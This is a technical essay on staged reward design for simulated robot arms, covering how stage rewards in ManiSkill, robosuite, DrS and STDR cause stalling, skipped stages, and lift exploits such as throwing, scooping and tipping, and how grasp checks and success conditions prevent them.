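In the cube-stacking task in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, each stage's reward replaces the earlier one, with wide gaps between the ranges. Reaching gives 0 to 2 points, holding the cube gives 4 to 5, having it on top of the other cube gives 6 to 7, and success gives 8. The table below compares this reward with others that order their stages, each divided by its maximum.

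| Stage | robosuite Stack | robosuite PickPlace, one object | ManiSkill cube stacking | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0–0.125 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.25 | 0–0.1 |
| Grasp | 0.125–0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5–0.625 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Lift | 0.5–0.75 | 0.35–0.5 | no separate stage | 0.2–0.4 |
| Carry to the target | part of lift | 0.5–0.7 | part of grasp | 0.4–0.6 |
| Object in place | 1 | 1 | 0.75–0.875 | 0.8 |
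| Hand released or moved away | no separate stage | no separate stage | 1 | 0.8–1 |

Lee and colleagues space the stages evenly with a general rule. The code checks the five stage rewards from last to first and picks the first one above 0.01. It adds the number of earlier stages to that reward and divides the sum by five. When the robot drops the object, the code picks an earlier stage, and the reward falls into that stage's range.

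If the reward ranges of consecutive stages just meet, the reward doesn't drop suddenly when the robot slips back slightly across a boundary. With gaps between the ranges, even a poor start on the next stage earns more than the best possible performance in the current one, but a brief slip back then loses more reward. Gaps also leave room for error in the reward terms, which is useful when a neural network produces them.

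Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, train such networks. For each stage k, a network learns to tell attempts that got past the stage from attempts that did not, and its output D supplies the dense part of the reward:

R = k + α·tanh(D)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any α below one half keeps the stages' reward ranges from overlapping. Mu and colleagues use one third, so the reward runs from 0.67 to 1.33 in stage 1 and from 1.67 to 2.33 in stage 2.

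They tested the rule on picking up and placing objects that the robot had not seen while the reward was being learned. Summing the network outputs for all stages did much worse than adding only the current stage's output to the stage number. This supports using ordered stages, but only for learned terms. The sum included networks for stages the robot had not yet reached, and their outputs may have been poor guides before then. A handwritten sum such as Lift's may not have this problem.

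In the same study, a reward equal to the stage number k, with no guidance within each stage, had limited success. Dividing the task into two stages instead of three slowed learning, and with one stage the learned reward failed to train new robots. The exact stage boundary mattered less, since learning changed little whether the object counted as placed within 2.5, 5 or 10 cm of the goal, as long as the final success condition stayed the same.

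A stage boundary can also cause problems when a reward term switches off. Mu and colleagues reproduce a handwritten reward from an earlier version of ManiSkill for opening a cabinet door. It gives the robot up to 1.5 points for how fast the door opens. Once the door is open far enough, this term stops, because the door should now come to rest. The code then adds a constant 1.5 points, on top of 2 points for the new stage. Without the constant, a robot opening the door quickly would lose 1.5 of the 2 points just as it earned them.

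### When finishing means letting go

The same door shows why a stage indicator should not always depend on the robot's current grip. The robot must release the handle after opening the door, but if every later stage required holding the handle, releasing it would return the robot to the first stage. Mu and colleagues therefore count the earlier stages as complete once a later one is reached, so an open door counts as past the grasping stage whether or not the gripper is on the handle.

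ManiSkill's stacking reward also rewards the release. Once the red cube rests on the green one, the reward is 6 plus the average of two scores, which measure how far the fingers have opened and how still the cube is. A Panda gripper still holding a 4 cm cube has its fingers half open, so if the cube is motionless, the reward is 6 + (0.5 + 1)/2 = 6.75. Letting go without disturbing the stack raises it to 8.

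### Payment at every step or only once

Lift gives a reward of 0.25 at every step in which the robot grasps the object. With a discount factor of 0.99, a long hold is worth a total of about 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25 at the moment of the grasp. A one-time reward of 0.25 would make the incentive about 100 times smaller.

A per-step reward also gives the arm a continuing incentive to hold the cube, because the reward stops if the cube falls. With a one-time bonus, the arm keeps the bonus after a drop and loses only the reward it would have earned in later stages. If the code gives the bonus for every new grasp, the arm can collect it repeatedly by opening and closing its fingers. The designer can prevent this by rewarding only the first grasp of an episode, or by penalizing the release, as potential-based shaping does. With a potential of 0.25 while the gripper holds the cube, the shaping reward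 is 0.2475 for a grasp, −0.0025 for each further step of holding, and −0.25 for a release.

A success reward can be collected at every step only if the episode continues after success, as it does in robosuite. If Lift instead ended at the first success, with its constants unchanged, lifting the cube would give a single normalised reward of 1. Holding the cube just below the required height would give 0.556 at every step, which adds up to more than 1 after two steps.

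### Rewards that depend on the past

The robosuite, ManiSkill and Lee rewards described above depend only on the current state. If the arm drops the object, the reward falls at once, and a second attempt earns the same stage rewards as the first. A bonus for the first grasp of an episode also depends on earlier events, so the code must record whether a grasp has already happened.

UniROS's *RX200 — Pick-and-Place*, the documentation of a task for a small five-joint arm, describes a dense reward that keeps a record of whether the cube has been lifted. The reward subtracts a multiple of the distance from the cube to a target and adds a bonus for every step the arm holds the cube. The target is first a point 15 cm above the cube's starting position, then switches to the final goal once the cube has reached that point. This makes the arm lift the cube before carrying it, without a separate lift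 term.

The switch breaks the rule about ranges. If the final goal is on the table 20 cm to the side, the cube is 25 cm from its new target when the lift ends, and the distance penalty jumps from nearly zero to 0.25 times the multiplier. An arm that stopped just short of the lift point would avoid the jump but would also miss the reward for reaching the final goal. Adding a constant at the switch, as in the cabinet reward, would fix the problem.

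The record also keeps the target at the final goal if the arm drops the cube after the switch, so the distance term no longer requires a lift. If the goal is on the table, dragging the cube there is then the shortest route, and only the grasp bonus still favours holding it.

If a policy's observations include only the positions of the arm and cube, the same observation can require an upward movement in one attempt and a sideways one in another, depending on which target is active. Adding the active target to the observations solves this.

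## Stalling in a stage and skipping one

Staged rewards tend to fail at the transitions between stages. An agent *stalls* when it stays in an intermediate stage because the reward there is worth more than trying to finish the task. It *skips a stage* when it collects a later stage's reward without completing an earlier stage.

### When holding on is worth more than finishing

Suppose a robot is holding a block above its target with 50 steps left in the episode. The reward for holding is 0.5 per step. If the robot opens its gripper, it gets no reward for 5 steps, then 1 per step if the block has landed properly and nothing if it has rolled away. Without discounting, the total reward is 50 × 0.5 = 25 for holding on and 45 for a successful release. If a release works with probability p, its expected total is 45p, which exceeds 25 only when p is above 25/45, or about 56%.

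So a robot that fails half its releases gets more reward by never letting go, even though the finished task gives twice as much reward per step. *Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) gives strictly more reward at each stage of a block-carrying task than at the one before, to keep the robot from remaining in an intermediate stage. The rewards in the example follow that rule, but the robot can still stall because the rule doesn't account for the steps without reward or the risk of failure.

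Releasing the block has a higher expected reward than holding it when the chance of success exceeds hN/(g(N − m)), where h is the points per step for holding, g is the points per step for a finished task, N is the number of steps left, and m is the number of steps without reward during the release. This threshold rises as time runs out. It is 67% with 20 steps left, and with fewer than 10, holding is always better. If the robot could recover a dropped block and be back above the target 25 steps after letting go, a failure would still earn 12.5 points, and the threshold would drop to 38%.

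Heavy discounting can matter more than any of this. A discount factor of 0.99 only moves the threshold from 56% to 57%, but at 0.8, holding is worth 2.5 and a release that never fails is worth 1.6, so the robot should keep holding, however skilled it is.

The threshold also applies to the robot's current skill, so stalling is a bigger problem during training than it appears from the final numbers. A policy that has just learned to carry the block may succeed at one release in ten, so it gets 4.5 points on average for releasing and 25 for holding. The algorithm then makes releases rarer, and the robot gets less practice at releasing the block, which is the one skill it lacks.

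A high threshold is harmless if the next step is easy. In ManiSkill's cube-stacking task, letting go of a stacked cube raises the reward from 6.75 to 8 per step, but knocking the cube off lowers it to 2 at most. With 50 steps left and no second try, releasing has to work roughly 80% of the time. It probably does, since a cube that already rests on another will usually stay there when the fingers open. (A later section describes a stacking agent that would not let go.)

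*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that stalled just short of its goal. The paper's system uses a vision-language model to write reward code, watch videos of the trained robot and revise the code. In one task, the robot had to plug a charger into a receptacle. It picked up the charger, carried it to the opening and hovered there until the episode ended, despite a success bonus of 10. The logged values for grasping, lifting, position and alignment add up to about 2.7 per step. If those are the rewards the robot received, four steps of hovering earn more than the bonus.

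The bonus may not be the whole explanation, though, because the robot would not have lost any of those terms by pushing the charger in unless success ended the episode. According to the model's diagnosis, the position term had levelled off near the receptacle, so the last centimetre added almost no reward. The revised reward adds a term proportional to exp(−d/0.01), with d in metres, which rises steeply over that centimetre and applies only while the robot holds the charger in line. The diagnosis is based on a video and a reward log, not a controlled test. The same study reports a clearer conflict between stages in a humanoid basketball task, where the reward for catching the ball suppressed attempts to throw it.

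### What each repair does to the sum

Ending the episode at success greatly strengthens the incentive to stall in this example. If finishing earns a single point and stops the episode, the robot gets 25 points for holding and 1 for finishing, so holding scores higher even if the robot can finish every time. The table gives the undiscounted totals under this rule and several alternatives.

| Reward rule | Hold for 50 steps | Release works | Release fails | Releasing pays if it works more than |
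|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step after success, episode continues | 25 | 45 | 0 | 56% |
| Single payment of 1, episode ends | 25 | 1 | 0 | never |
| Single payment of 100, episode ends | 25 | 100 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 per step after success, episode continues | 25 | 90 | 0 | 28% |
| Change in score only | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
| Payment of 1, episode ends, time cost of 1 per step | −25 | −4 | −50 | 54% |
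| Time cost of 1 per step and no other reward, episode ends | −50 | −5 | −50 | 0% |

The simplest fix is a larger final reward, but how large it must be depends on how long the robot could otherwise wait. A final reward of 100 is more than enough with 50 steps left. With 200 steps left, the robot can also earn 100 by holding, so even a perfect release earns no more than holding. Letting the episode continue after success avoids this problem, because the reward for finishing then also grows with the remaining time.

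The designer can also reward the release itself. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) gives a weight of 100 to releasing the object in the goal and 10 to grasping its handle. In the late stages, it also rewards the policy for lowering the probability of its grasp action, which gives the robot some guidance during steps that would otherwise earn no reward.

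Rewarding the robot only for changes in the state's score means it gains nothing by waiting. This is potential-based shaping without the discount. In the table, the score is 0 while the block is loose, 0.5 while the robot holds it above the target, and 1 when it is in place. The chance of success needed to make releasing worthwhile falls only slightly, to 50%, but it no longer depends on how many steps are left or on whether the episode ends at success. Adding a one-time reward of 1 for success lowers it to 25%. If the designer rewards only new best scores and doesn't penalize drops in score, any chance of success makes releasing worthwhile.

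Per-step rewards can also make a robot rush. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to carry a person from a bed to a wheelchair. When they rewarded precise placement at every step, the robot raced to the goal to collect the reward for longer and placed the person less precisely. In a 300-step episode, for example, arriving at step 150 with a precision score of 0.8 would earn 120 points, while arriving at step 180 with a score of 0.9 would earn 108. Miller and colleagues then rewarded the change in the score instead, so arriving early earned nothing extra. They describe this behaviour but don't give success rates for the two versions.

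A time penalty discourages stalling only if it stops when the task is finished. In an episode of fixed length, subtracting the same amount from every step lowers all the totals equally and changes no decision. If success ends the episode, the penalty still has to outweigh the reward for holding. In the example with a one-time reward of 1, holding still earns more than even a guaranteed success if the penalty is below 0.53 per step.

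A robot that gets no partial rewards and is penalized for every time step has no reason to wait. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested such a penalty in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated two-joint arm lost 1 point per step until its fingertip came to rest in a target. They compared this penalty with a distance reward that added a bonus inside the target, and with a reward of 1 for every step inside. The arm learned most slowly this way, but over 30 runs with each reward, the policies trained with the penalty reached the target about three times as fast as the others in the easier version of the task and twice as fast in the harder one. They also stayed inside the target longer.

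That result may not carry over to grasping, because it depends on the untrained arm succeeding by accident often enough. Vasan and colleagues considered ten such successes in 20,000 steps sufficient. Random motion can bring a fingertip into a target that often, but it will rarely grasp a block, carry it and set it down.

### Rewards for stages that never happened

A robot can skip a stage when the indicator for a later stage checks only a proxy for what that stage requires. Suppose a pick-and-place reward gives 0.25 per step for reaching the block, 0.5 for grasping it, 0.75 for bringing it to the goal and 1 for placing it. If the third indicator checks only that the gripper is near the goal, a robot can move its empty gripper straight there and receive 0.75 per step, while a robot that is still learning to grasp gets at most 0.5.

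Skipping a stage then leads to stalling. With 50 steps left, the empty gripper earns 37.5 points by staying put. Going back for the block might take 20 steps at no more than 0.5 points each, so even a flawless recovery earns at most 40 points in total, only 2.5 more than staying. Fixes for stalling can make this worse, because raising the reward for a late stage also raises the reward for triggering its indicator falsely.

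One safeguard is to choose a proxy that is hard to satisfy without completing the earlier stages. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021) uses a stacking reward that tests whether the top object is close to a point 4 cm above the bottom one, so moving an empty gripper there earns no reward. The test for a finished stack also uses only the objects' positions, so it can pass while the gripper is still holding the top object. The reward therefore includes a last stage for moving the gripper away.

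Another safeguard is to require a stage to pass several tests. In *SUN* (2026), a language model adjusts the weights of a staged reward. Each reward component has its own constraint check, and a stage is complete only when all of its checks pass. For the carrying stage above, the checks could be that the fingers hold the block and that the block itself is near the goal.

A robot can also undo a stage after completing it. Miller and colleagues reward their humanoid for returning to its default posture once it has put the person down. Without a further condition, it could push the person out of place while backing away and still collect this reward. They therefore multiply the posture reward by a soft gate that closes if any tracked point on the person's body moves away from its goal.

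A robot can sometimes skip a stage because the task's success condition doesn't require it. Mu and colleagues removed single-door cabinets from their door-opening experiments because a robot could open them by kicking the side of the door. Their stage indicators count any open door as past the grasping stage, and their success condition requires only that the door be open and motionless, so kicking is a valid solution. A designer who wants the robot to use the handle has to include that in the success condition.

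### Learning the reward within each stage

Writing a staged reward by hand takes a lot of work. The cabinet-door reward that Mu and colleagues reproduce from ManiSkill has more than 100 lines of code and over 20 constants to tune, and took its designers more than a month. Their method, DrS (Dense reward learning from Stages), needs two yes-or-no functions for the same task, which check whether the gripper holds the handle and whether the door is open enough. These take 7 lines and leave one constant to choose. The task's success condition provides the final test, which checks that the door is motionless.

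DrS labels each attempt with the furthest stage it reached and trains its stage networks on those labels. The reward is the stage number k plus a bounded score from the current stage's network, R = k + α·tanh(D). This leaves a gap of 1 − 2α between stages, so with α at one third, any state in the next stage earns at least a third of a point more than the best state in the current one.

This ordering may explain why summing the outputs of all the networks did so much worse. Suppose three networks give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 for a gripper that has not yet grasped the object, and 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5 for one that has. The sum is 1.9 before the grasp and 0.6 after it, so the robot would lose reward by grasping the object. Adding only the current stage's output to the stage number prevents this.

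It does not rule out stalling. If the robot in the earlier example were at the top of stage 1, receiving 1.33 per step, and the next stage gave its minimum of 1.67, a release with 5 steps without reward would have to work 89% of the time to be worth trying. This threshold is higher than the earlier 56% because the ratio between the two rewards is smaller. Mu and colleagues also train with a discount factor of 0.8, at which the loss from 5 steps without reward would outweigh the gain from the next stage. Their tasks mostly avoid such gaps. In pick-and-place, the robot finishes by holding the object still in mid-air, and in door opening it stays in the same stage when it lets go of the handle.

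DrS needs successful attempts to learn from. In the pick-and-place experiments, Mu and colleagues supplied 100 demonstrations from a robot already trained by reinforcement learning, although the method can work without them. DrS therefore reduces the code needed, but the training tasks still have to be solved. The learned reward can then be reused. Mu and colleagues learned it on 74 household objects and used it to train new policies on about 1,600 other objects. These policies did about as well as policies trained with the hand-written reward. They report the same for turning faucets, but not for cabinet doors.

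A reused reward also stays fixed while a new policy trains on it. When a robot learns its reward and policy together, the policy has to adapt to a reward that keeps changing, which *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration and Stable Planning for Sparse-Reward Manipulation from Limited Demonstrations* calls a moving target. DrS has this problem while it learns the reward, but not when new robots train on the finished reward.

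### Stage and progress from video

DrS still needs a person to write the stage indicators, and other methods need labelled data. According to *SARM2* (2026), an earlier stage-based reward model required a stage label for every video frame. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, have a vision-language model divide expert videos into stages instead, using 30 demonstrations per task. One network then learns to recognise the current stage from recent images, and another estimates progress within it. Their method, STDR, uses the reward

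R = k/K + p/K,

where K is the number of stages, k is the current stage counted from 0, and p is the progress within it, from 0 to 1. Success pays 1. With four stages, a robot halfway through the second earns 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375.

Unlike in DrS, the reward ranges of neighbouring stages meet without a gap. Progress of 0.95 in the last of four stages gives a reward of 0.9875, so finishing raises the reward by little more than 0.01 per step. If success ended the episode, a policy that hovered just short of it would collect more reward after two steps than one that finished. Yang and colleagues don't report this stalling, but anyone reusing the formula should check what happens at success.

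The method's main protection against skipping is a learned *grasp gate*. The gripper takes up only a small part of the image, so the stage network can easily fail to detect whether the gripper is holding anything. A separate small network predicts from visual features whether the grasp is stable, and the stage number can move past grasping only if it predicts a stable grasp. The method also resets the stage to 0 when the images differ too much from the expert videos.

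Yang and colleagues removed the gate in two simulated tasks, Pick-Place and Coffee-Push, so that stage changes depended only on closeness. The reward then moved to the next stage before the robot had a secure grasp, which they call "stage leakage". The robot often headed for the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. The researchers ran each version four times and show learning curves, but don't count how often each failure occurred.

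Two other ablations, on opening a window and pressing a button, tested the parts of the formula separately. Using the stage number alone made learning slower and more variable between runs. Using a single progress estimate for the whole task, without stages, lowered the final success rate.

The ManiSkill results show how much harder grasping is for this kind of reward. Every method in the table except imitation uses PPO, and each figure is the best saved policy's success rate over 50 test episodes.

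| Training signal | PullCube | PushCube | PickCube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written dense reward | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.961 |
| STDR | 0.959 | 0.943 | 0.632 |
| Imitation of the same demonstrations | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.060 |
| Sparse reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

On pulling and pushing, the learned and hand-written rewards perform about the same, within the spread of the results. On PickCube, the only one of the three tasks that requires a grasp, the learned reward reaches 0.632 and the hand-written one 0.961. The claim that STDR matches or surpasses hand-written rewards on several difficult tasks therefore doesn't extend to PickCube. The learned reward still does much better there than the sparse reward, which reaches 0.010, and than imitation from the same demonstrations.

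The experiments don't isolate the cause of the gap. It is probably partly due to the hand-written reward using the cube's exact position and the grasp state from the simulator, while STDR has to infer them from images. ManiSkill's PickCube reward also covers every step needed for success. Once the cube is at its goal, the robot only has to stop moving, and the reward keeps rising as it slows to a stop.

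Yang and colleagues suggest adding touch and joint-position signals, which could help the method recognise a grasp. They note that the method suits tasks whose stages come in a consistent order. They have not yet used its reward to train a policy on a real robot, only to score recorded videos of a physical arm. The reward rose steadily during successful attempts and stayed low in failures such as a dropped object.

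## Grasp checks that stop pushing, scooping and throwing

Yang and colleagues' grasp gate has to detect from images whether the gripper is holding an object. A simulator can supply exact positions and contact forces, but the designer still has to turn them into a *grasp check*, a test of whether the robot is holding the object. Many lift rewards have no such test and depend only on the object's height.

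*Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (2021) trained a physical robot hand to lift an object with the reward −|z − z_goal|, where z is the object's height and z_goal the target height. *FOCUS* (Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar, 2026) gives a simulated arm 15 points per step once a cube's height exceeds 4 cm, and up to 7.5 more from a smoother height term. The arm therefore earns about 22 points per step from these two terms when the cube is 12 cm up, whether or not the fingers are holding it. A separate term, worth up to 8, rewards closing the fingers within 7 cm of the cube but doesn't depend on whether the cube is between them.

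### Raising an object without gripping it

An arm can *wedge* an object by pressing it against a wall with one finger and dragging it upwards, or by trapping it between a finger and the palm. *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments* (2020) includes a task in which an arm must lift an object out of a box, with walls on every side. An arm can also *scoop* an object by sliding its fingers underneath and carrying it on top.

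Whether a scoop counts as an exploit depends on the task. If the object only has to leave the table, scooping is a valid solution. It becomes a problem if the robot must later turn the object over or carry it quickly, because nothing holds the object down.

*Tipping* raises the object's reference point while part of the object stays on the table. The centre of a 4 cm cube is 2 cm above the table when the cube lies flat, 2.8 cm when it balances on an edge and 3.5 cm when it balances on a corner. SAPIEN's 4 cm threshold is therefore just high enough for its cube. It would fail for a 4 × 4 × 12 cm block, whose centre rises from 2 to 6 cm when the arm stands it on end.

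The repair is to measure from the object's lowest point. On a real robot without touch sensors, *Learning by Playing* (2018) gives the full lift reward when the lowest point is 7.5 cm above the table, and a proportional reward below that. For a box with half-sides a, b and c, the height of the lowest point is

z_low = z − a|u| − b|v| − c|w|,

where z is the height of the centre, and u, v and w are the vertical components of unit vectors along the box's three axes. For the 4 cm cube on its edge, this gives 2.83 − 2(0.707) − 2(0.707) = 0, so tipping earns nothing.

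*Pushing* can satisfy a task whose goal is close to the table, even though it doesn't lift the object. In ManiSkill's cube-picking task, the goal is between 0 and 30 cm above the cube's resting height, so a cube on the table can be within the 2.5 cm tolerance of about one goal in twelve. The success condition doesn't include the grasp check, so sliding the cube beneath such a goal and stopping earns the full reward.

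### When a throw beats a hold

Suppose the reward is 1 point for each step the cube spends above a height threshold. If a thrown cube peaks at a height h above the threshold, it stays above it for

t = 2√(2h/g)

seconds, where g is 9.81 m/s². For h = 0.2 m, t is about 0.4 seconds, or 8 steps at robosuite's default of 20 steps per second. An arm that lifts the cube by step 100 of a 1,000-step episode and holds it to the end gets 900 points, compared with 8 for the throw.

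Throwing harder doesn't close the gap, because the time above the threshold grows only with the square root of the throw's peak height above it. To stay above the threshold for 2 seconds, the cube would have to peak 4.9 m above it. Holding can still earn less reward than throwing under other rules, or when the robot is bad at holding. In the table below, the throw peaks 20 cm above the threshold and the robot holds the cube 10 cm above it.

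| Reward rule and situation | Throw | Hold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per step above the threshold, 900 steps left | 8 | 900 | Hold |
| 1 point per step above the threshold, 30 steps left, one hold in five works | 8 | 6 | Throw |
| 100 points on crossing the threshold, episode ends | 100 | 100 | The faster one |
| 1 point per cm of peak height above the threshold | 20 | 10 | Throw |
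| 1 point per cm gained above the threshold, minus 1 per cm lost | 0 | 10 | Hold |

A robot that can lift the cube but always loses its grip within 8 steps earns less reward than it would by throwing the cube. If a hold either lasts to the end or fails at once, a reliable throw earns more reward on average whenever the chance of holding is below 8/N, where N is the number of steps left. The threshold is 0.9% with 900 steps left and 27% with 30. A discount factor of 0.99 raises the 900-step threshold to about 8%, because it reduces the value of a long hold much more than that of a throw. In short episodes, a policy can therefore learn to throw before it learns to hold, and then get less practice at holding.

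Ending the episode at the first success removes any advantage of holding the object. In SAPIEN's tutorial, an upward flick of only about 0.63 m/s raises the object the 2 cm needed to earn the 100-point bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus is worth 67 points at the start of the episode if a flick earns it after 40 steps, and 55 if a careful lift earns it after 60.

*Lift*, a task in the DexSuite simulation suite, also ends at success. The cube must reach the target height and be within 5 cm of the target horizontally, which excludes wild throws but not a toss straight up. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also ends its simulated picking task at a successful lift. Its lift bonus requires the block's height to be between 17 and 23 cm. A block tossed to exactly 20 cm stays in that range for about 0.16 seconds, so the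 upper limit doesn't rule out throwing.

The large completion bonus that the previous section used to prevent stalling can encourage throwing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks* (2017) ends the episode once a prism is high enough and gives a bonus larger than anything the robot could earn by waiting in the best intermediate state. The bonus depends only on height, so the robot can also earn it by throwing the prism.

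Rewarding peak height causes the same problem when the episode doesn't end. Kedia and colleagues reward a hand only for getting closer to an object than it has been before. If a designer applied that rule to height, a policy that threw a cube would keep all the reward for the cube's rise even after it fell.

A designer can also discourage throwing by rewarding a different movement. In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022), a small reward for keeping the gripper near its starting position helped a robot find plans that flipped objects in place instead of flicking them from the side. The same reward would discourage lifting, which requires the gripper to move away from the table.

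### Contact on both finger pads

The default check in robosuite's *Environment* documentation requires at least one collision shape on the left finger pad and one on the right to touch the object. This excludes a cube in flight, a cube pinned to a wall by one finger and a cube trapped between one finger and the palm. The check doesn't require a minimum force or restrict where the pads touch, so a scoop passes if the cube rests on both pads. Two nearly closed fingers pressing on the cube's top face can also pass.

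Touching an object on both sides is also not enough to carry it. As MotrixSim's *Grasp Contact Mechanics Benchmark* explains, the horizontal forces from the two fingers cancel, so vertical friction has to support the object's weight. If each finger presses with force N and the friction coefficient is μ, the grip can support the object only if 2μN is at least its weight. A 100 g cube weighs 0.98 N, so with μ = 0.5 each finger has to press with at least 0.98 N. A lighter touch can pass robosuite's check but won't lift the cube.

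A grasp check protects a lift reward only if the lift reward depends on the check. In robosuite's Lift task, the grasp and lift terms are separate, so an arm that carries the cube without passing the grasp check loses the 0.25 points for grasping but can still get 2 of the 2.25 points, or 89% of the maximum.

*Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments* also checks for contact from both fingers and rewards it with 0.35 per step. Height adds at most 0.15, so the reward is lower for an ungripped object in the air than for a gripped one on the floor of the box. But the task adds 150 for success, which equals 300 steps of the maximum staged reward. Success requires only that the object is above the box, so throwing it or scraping it up the wall would earn the bonus.

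For hands with more fingers, *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (2025) uses a similar gate and gives the lift reward only while the thumb and at least one other finger touch the object.

### The strength and direction of the force

According to ManiSkill's *mani_skill.agents* documentation, each robot model has its own grasp check. The Panda gripper's check uses the size and direction of the contact force on each finger. A minimum force excludes light touches, and a limit on direction can exclude scooping and pressing from above.

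Friction determines how strict the direction limit can be. When a finger pinches the side of a cube, friction can tilt the contact force away from the finger's closing direction by at most arctan μ. When the finger presses on the top face or supports the cube from below, the force is at least 90° − arctan μ away from the closing direction. With μ = 0.5, a pinch stays within 27° and a scoop is beyond 63°, so any limit between those angles separates pinches from scoops. With μ = 1, both angles are 45°, which leaves no margin. A limit close to 90° excludes few scoops in which friction also acts on the fingers.

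A force check can also measure the wrong force. For a pick-and-place task, Grigorov and colleagues count an object as grasped if a contact sensor reads more than 0.3 N and the fingers are more than half closed. The code calls the sensor "object_contact_sensor" and reads a net force. If the sensor is attached to the object, the reading includes the table's support force, and any object heavier than about 31 g passes the force test while lying untouched on the table. The gripper could then pass the whole check by closing its fingers more than halfway anywhere. Filtering the reading to include only forces between the fingers and the object would prevent this.

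### The position of the fingers

A reward can check for a grasp using the fingers' positions instead of measured contact. Meta-World does this by scoring the finger pads' positions relative to the object. A grasp is likely if the pads are on opposite sides of the object and the gripper has closed around it. This score also gives a gradual signal before contact. However, it doesn't distinguish a firm grip from a loose one, and it can be high when the fingers surround the object without pressing on it.

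Finger opening alone is a weaker test. The 2017 concept-network reward counts the fingers as pinched when the distance between them is small, which is also true of an empty closed hand. Grigorov and colleagues require the fingers to be more than half closed, which an empty hand can also satisfy. Their test also rejects firm grasps of objects 4 cm wide or wider, because each of the Panda's two fingers opens by up to 4 cm, leaving a 4 cm gap when they are half closed.

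Real robots have a similar difficulty with small objects. A grasp detector from tue-robotics records the hand motor's position, closes the gripper slightly and compares the new position with the old one. According to its documentation, this method can't determine whether the gripper is holding something if the object is too small or thin. With a sheet of card between the fingers, the gripper closes almost as far as it does when empty.

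### Height and distance together

Lift tasks in the style of Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-learning software, often check an object's height and its distance from the gripper instead of measuring contact. MotrixLab, for example, gives the lift reward only when the object is above 4 cm and within 5 cm of the gripper. A cube thrown at 2 m/s leaves that 5 cm range in 0.025 seconds, half a step at 20 steps per second, unless the gripper follows it up. The throw in the earlier table would therefore earn at most about one point, compared with 8 under a height-only reward.

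The distance condition also guards against a height threshold that is set too low. MotrixLab starts each episode with the cube at a height of 5 cm. If the 4 cm height threshold is measured from the same zero level, a height-only term would reward an untouched cube until it settled. The distance condition does not rule out wedging or scooping the cube.

A smaller distance threshold excludes more of these cases. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* gives its height reward only when the centre of the gripper is within 1 cm of the object's centre. With a 5 cm cube, there is no reward when the fingertips rest on the top face or the cube lies on top of the fingertips, because the fingertips are then 2.5 cm from the cube's centre. The threshold also excludes some firm grips, such as one 2 cm above the centre of the 10 cm tall cylinder in the same paper.

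### The simulator's own record

Some simulators make grasping easier by artificially attaching objects to the gripper, and they keep a record of what is attached. The *grasp_reward* in BEHAVIOR, a suite of simulated household tasks, uses this record as its grasp check, so its strictness depends on the attachment mode, which is set outside the reward. In the "assisted" mode described by BEHAVIOR, an object attaches if it touches the fingers and is between them. In "sticky" mode, any object that touches the fingers attaches, so brushing against a cube counts as a grasp and the cube then rises with the hand.

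In "physical" mode, only friction and finger force hold the object. A designer who switches to this mode should confirm that the record still registers grasps, because the reward reads a variable from the assisted system. The code also has no penalty for dropping the object, though a comment lists one as future work. A robot that drops the object loses only its grasp reward until it picks the object up again.

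### Adding conditions to success

A grasp check tests a single moment, so a robot can pass it just before losing the object. To prevent this, designers can add a *minimum holding time*. The code counts the steps in which the object is high enough and resets the count to zero when the object drops below that height.

The required holding time has to be longer than a thrown object stays above the height threshold. Hugging Face's *Cyclops Reorient*, a log of training runs for turning an object in a hand, lists a hold of 5 steps. If a lifting task used the same hold at 20 steps per second, the 8-step throw would pass. With a hold of 20 steps, or 1 second, a throw would pass only if it peaked more than 1.2 m above the threshold.

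Requiring a longer hold makes success rarer early in training. If the grip has a 10% chance of failing at each step, a 20-step hold succeeds only 12% of the time. Training can instead reward every step the object is in the air, with the full hold required only when evaluating the policy. If the reward itself depends on the number of steps held so far, the network that estimates future reward needs that number as an input, as with Kedia and colleagues' record of the closest approach.

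*Low object speed* excludes most throws without the need for a counter. ManiSkill's stacking task requires the upper cube to move at less than 1 cm/s. A cube thrown straight up is that slow for only about 2 milliseconds around its peak. If the code checks every 50 milliseconds, the chance that a check falls within that window is roughly 4%. A cube that is also drifting sideways at more than 1 cm/s fails the check even at its peak.

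The speed condition can also reject a good result when the physics is noisy. According to a comment in the stacking code, GPU simulation can give a high rotation speed for a cube that isn't turning. The task allows up to 0.5 radians per second of rotation, which leaves some room for this error.

Checking that the robot is motionless does not rule out throwing the cube. ManiSkill's cube-picking task requires joint speeds below 0.2 but puts no limit on the cube's speed. A cube whose throw peaks exactly at the goal stays within 2.5 cm of it for 0.14 seconds, and the throw counts as a success if the arm has stopped for just one step in that time. This would be hard to learn, and the reward for carrying a gripped cube leads towards an easier solution. Requiring the cube to be still as well would prevent such throws from counting.

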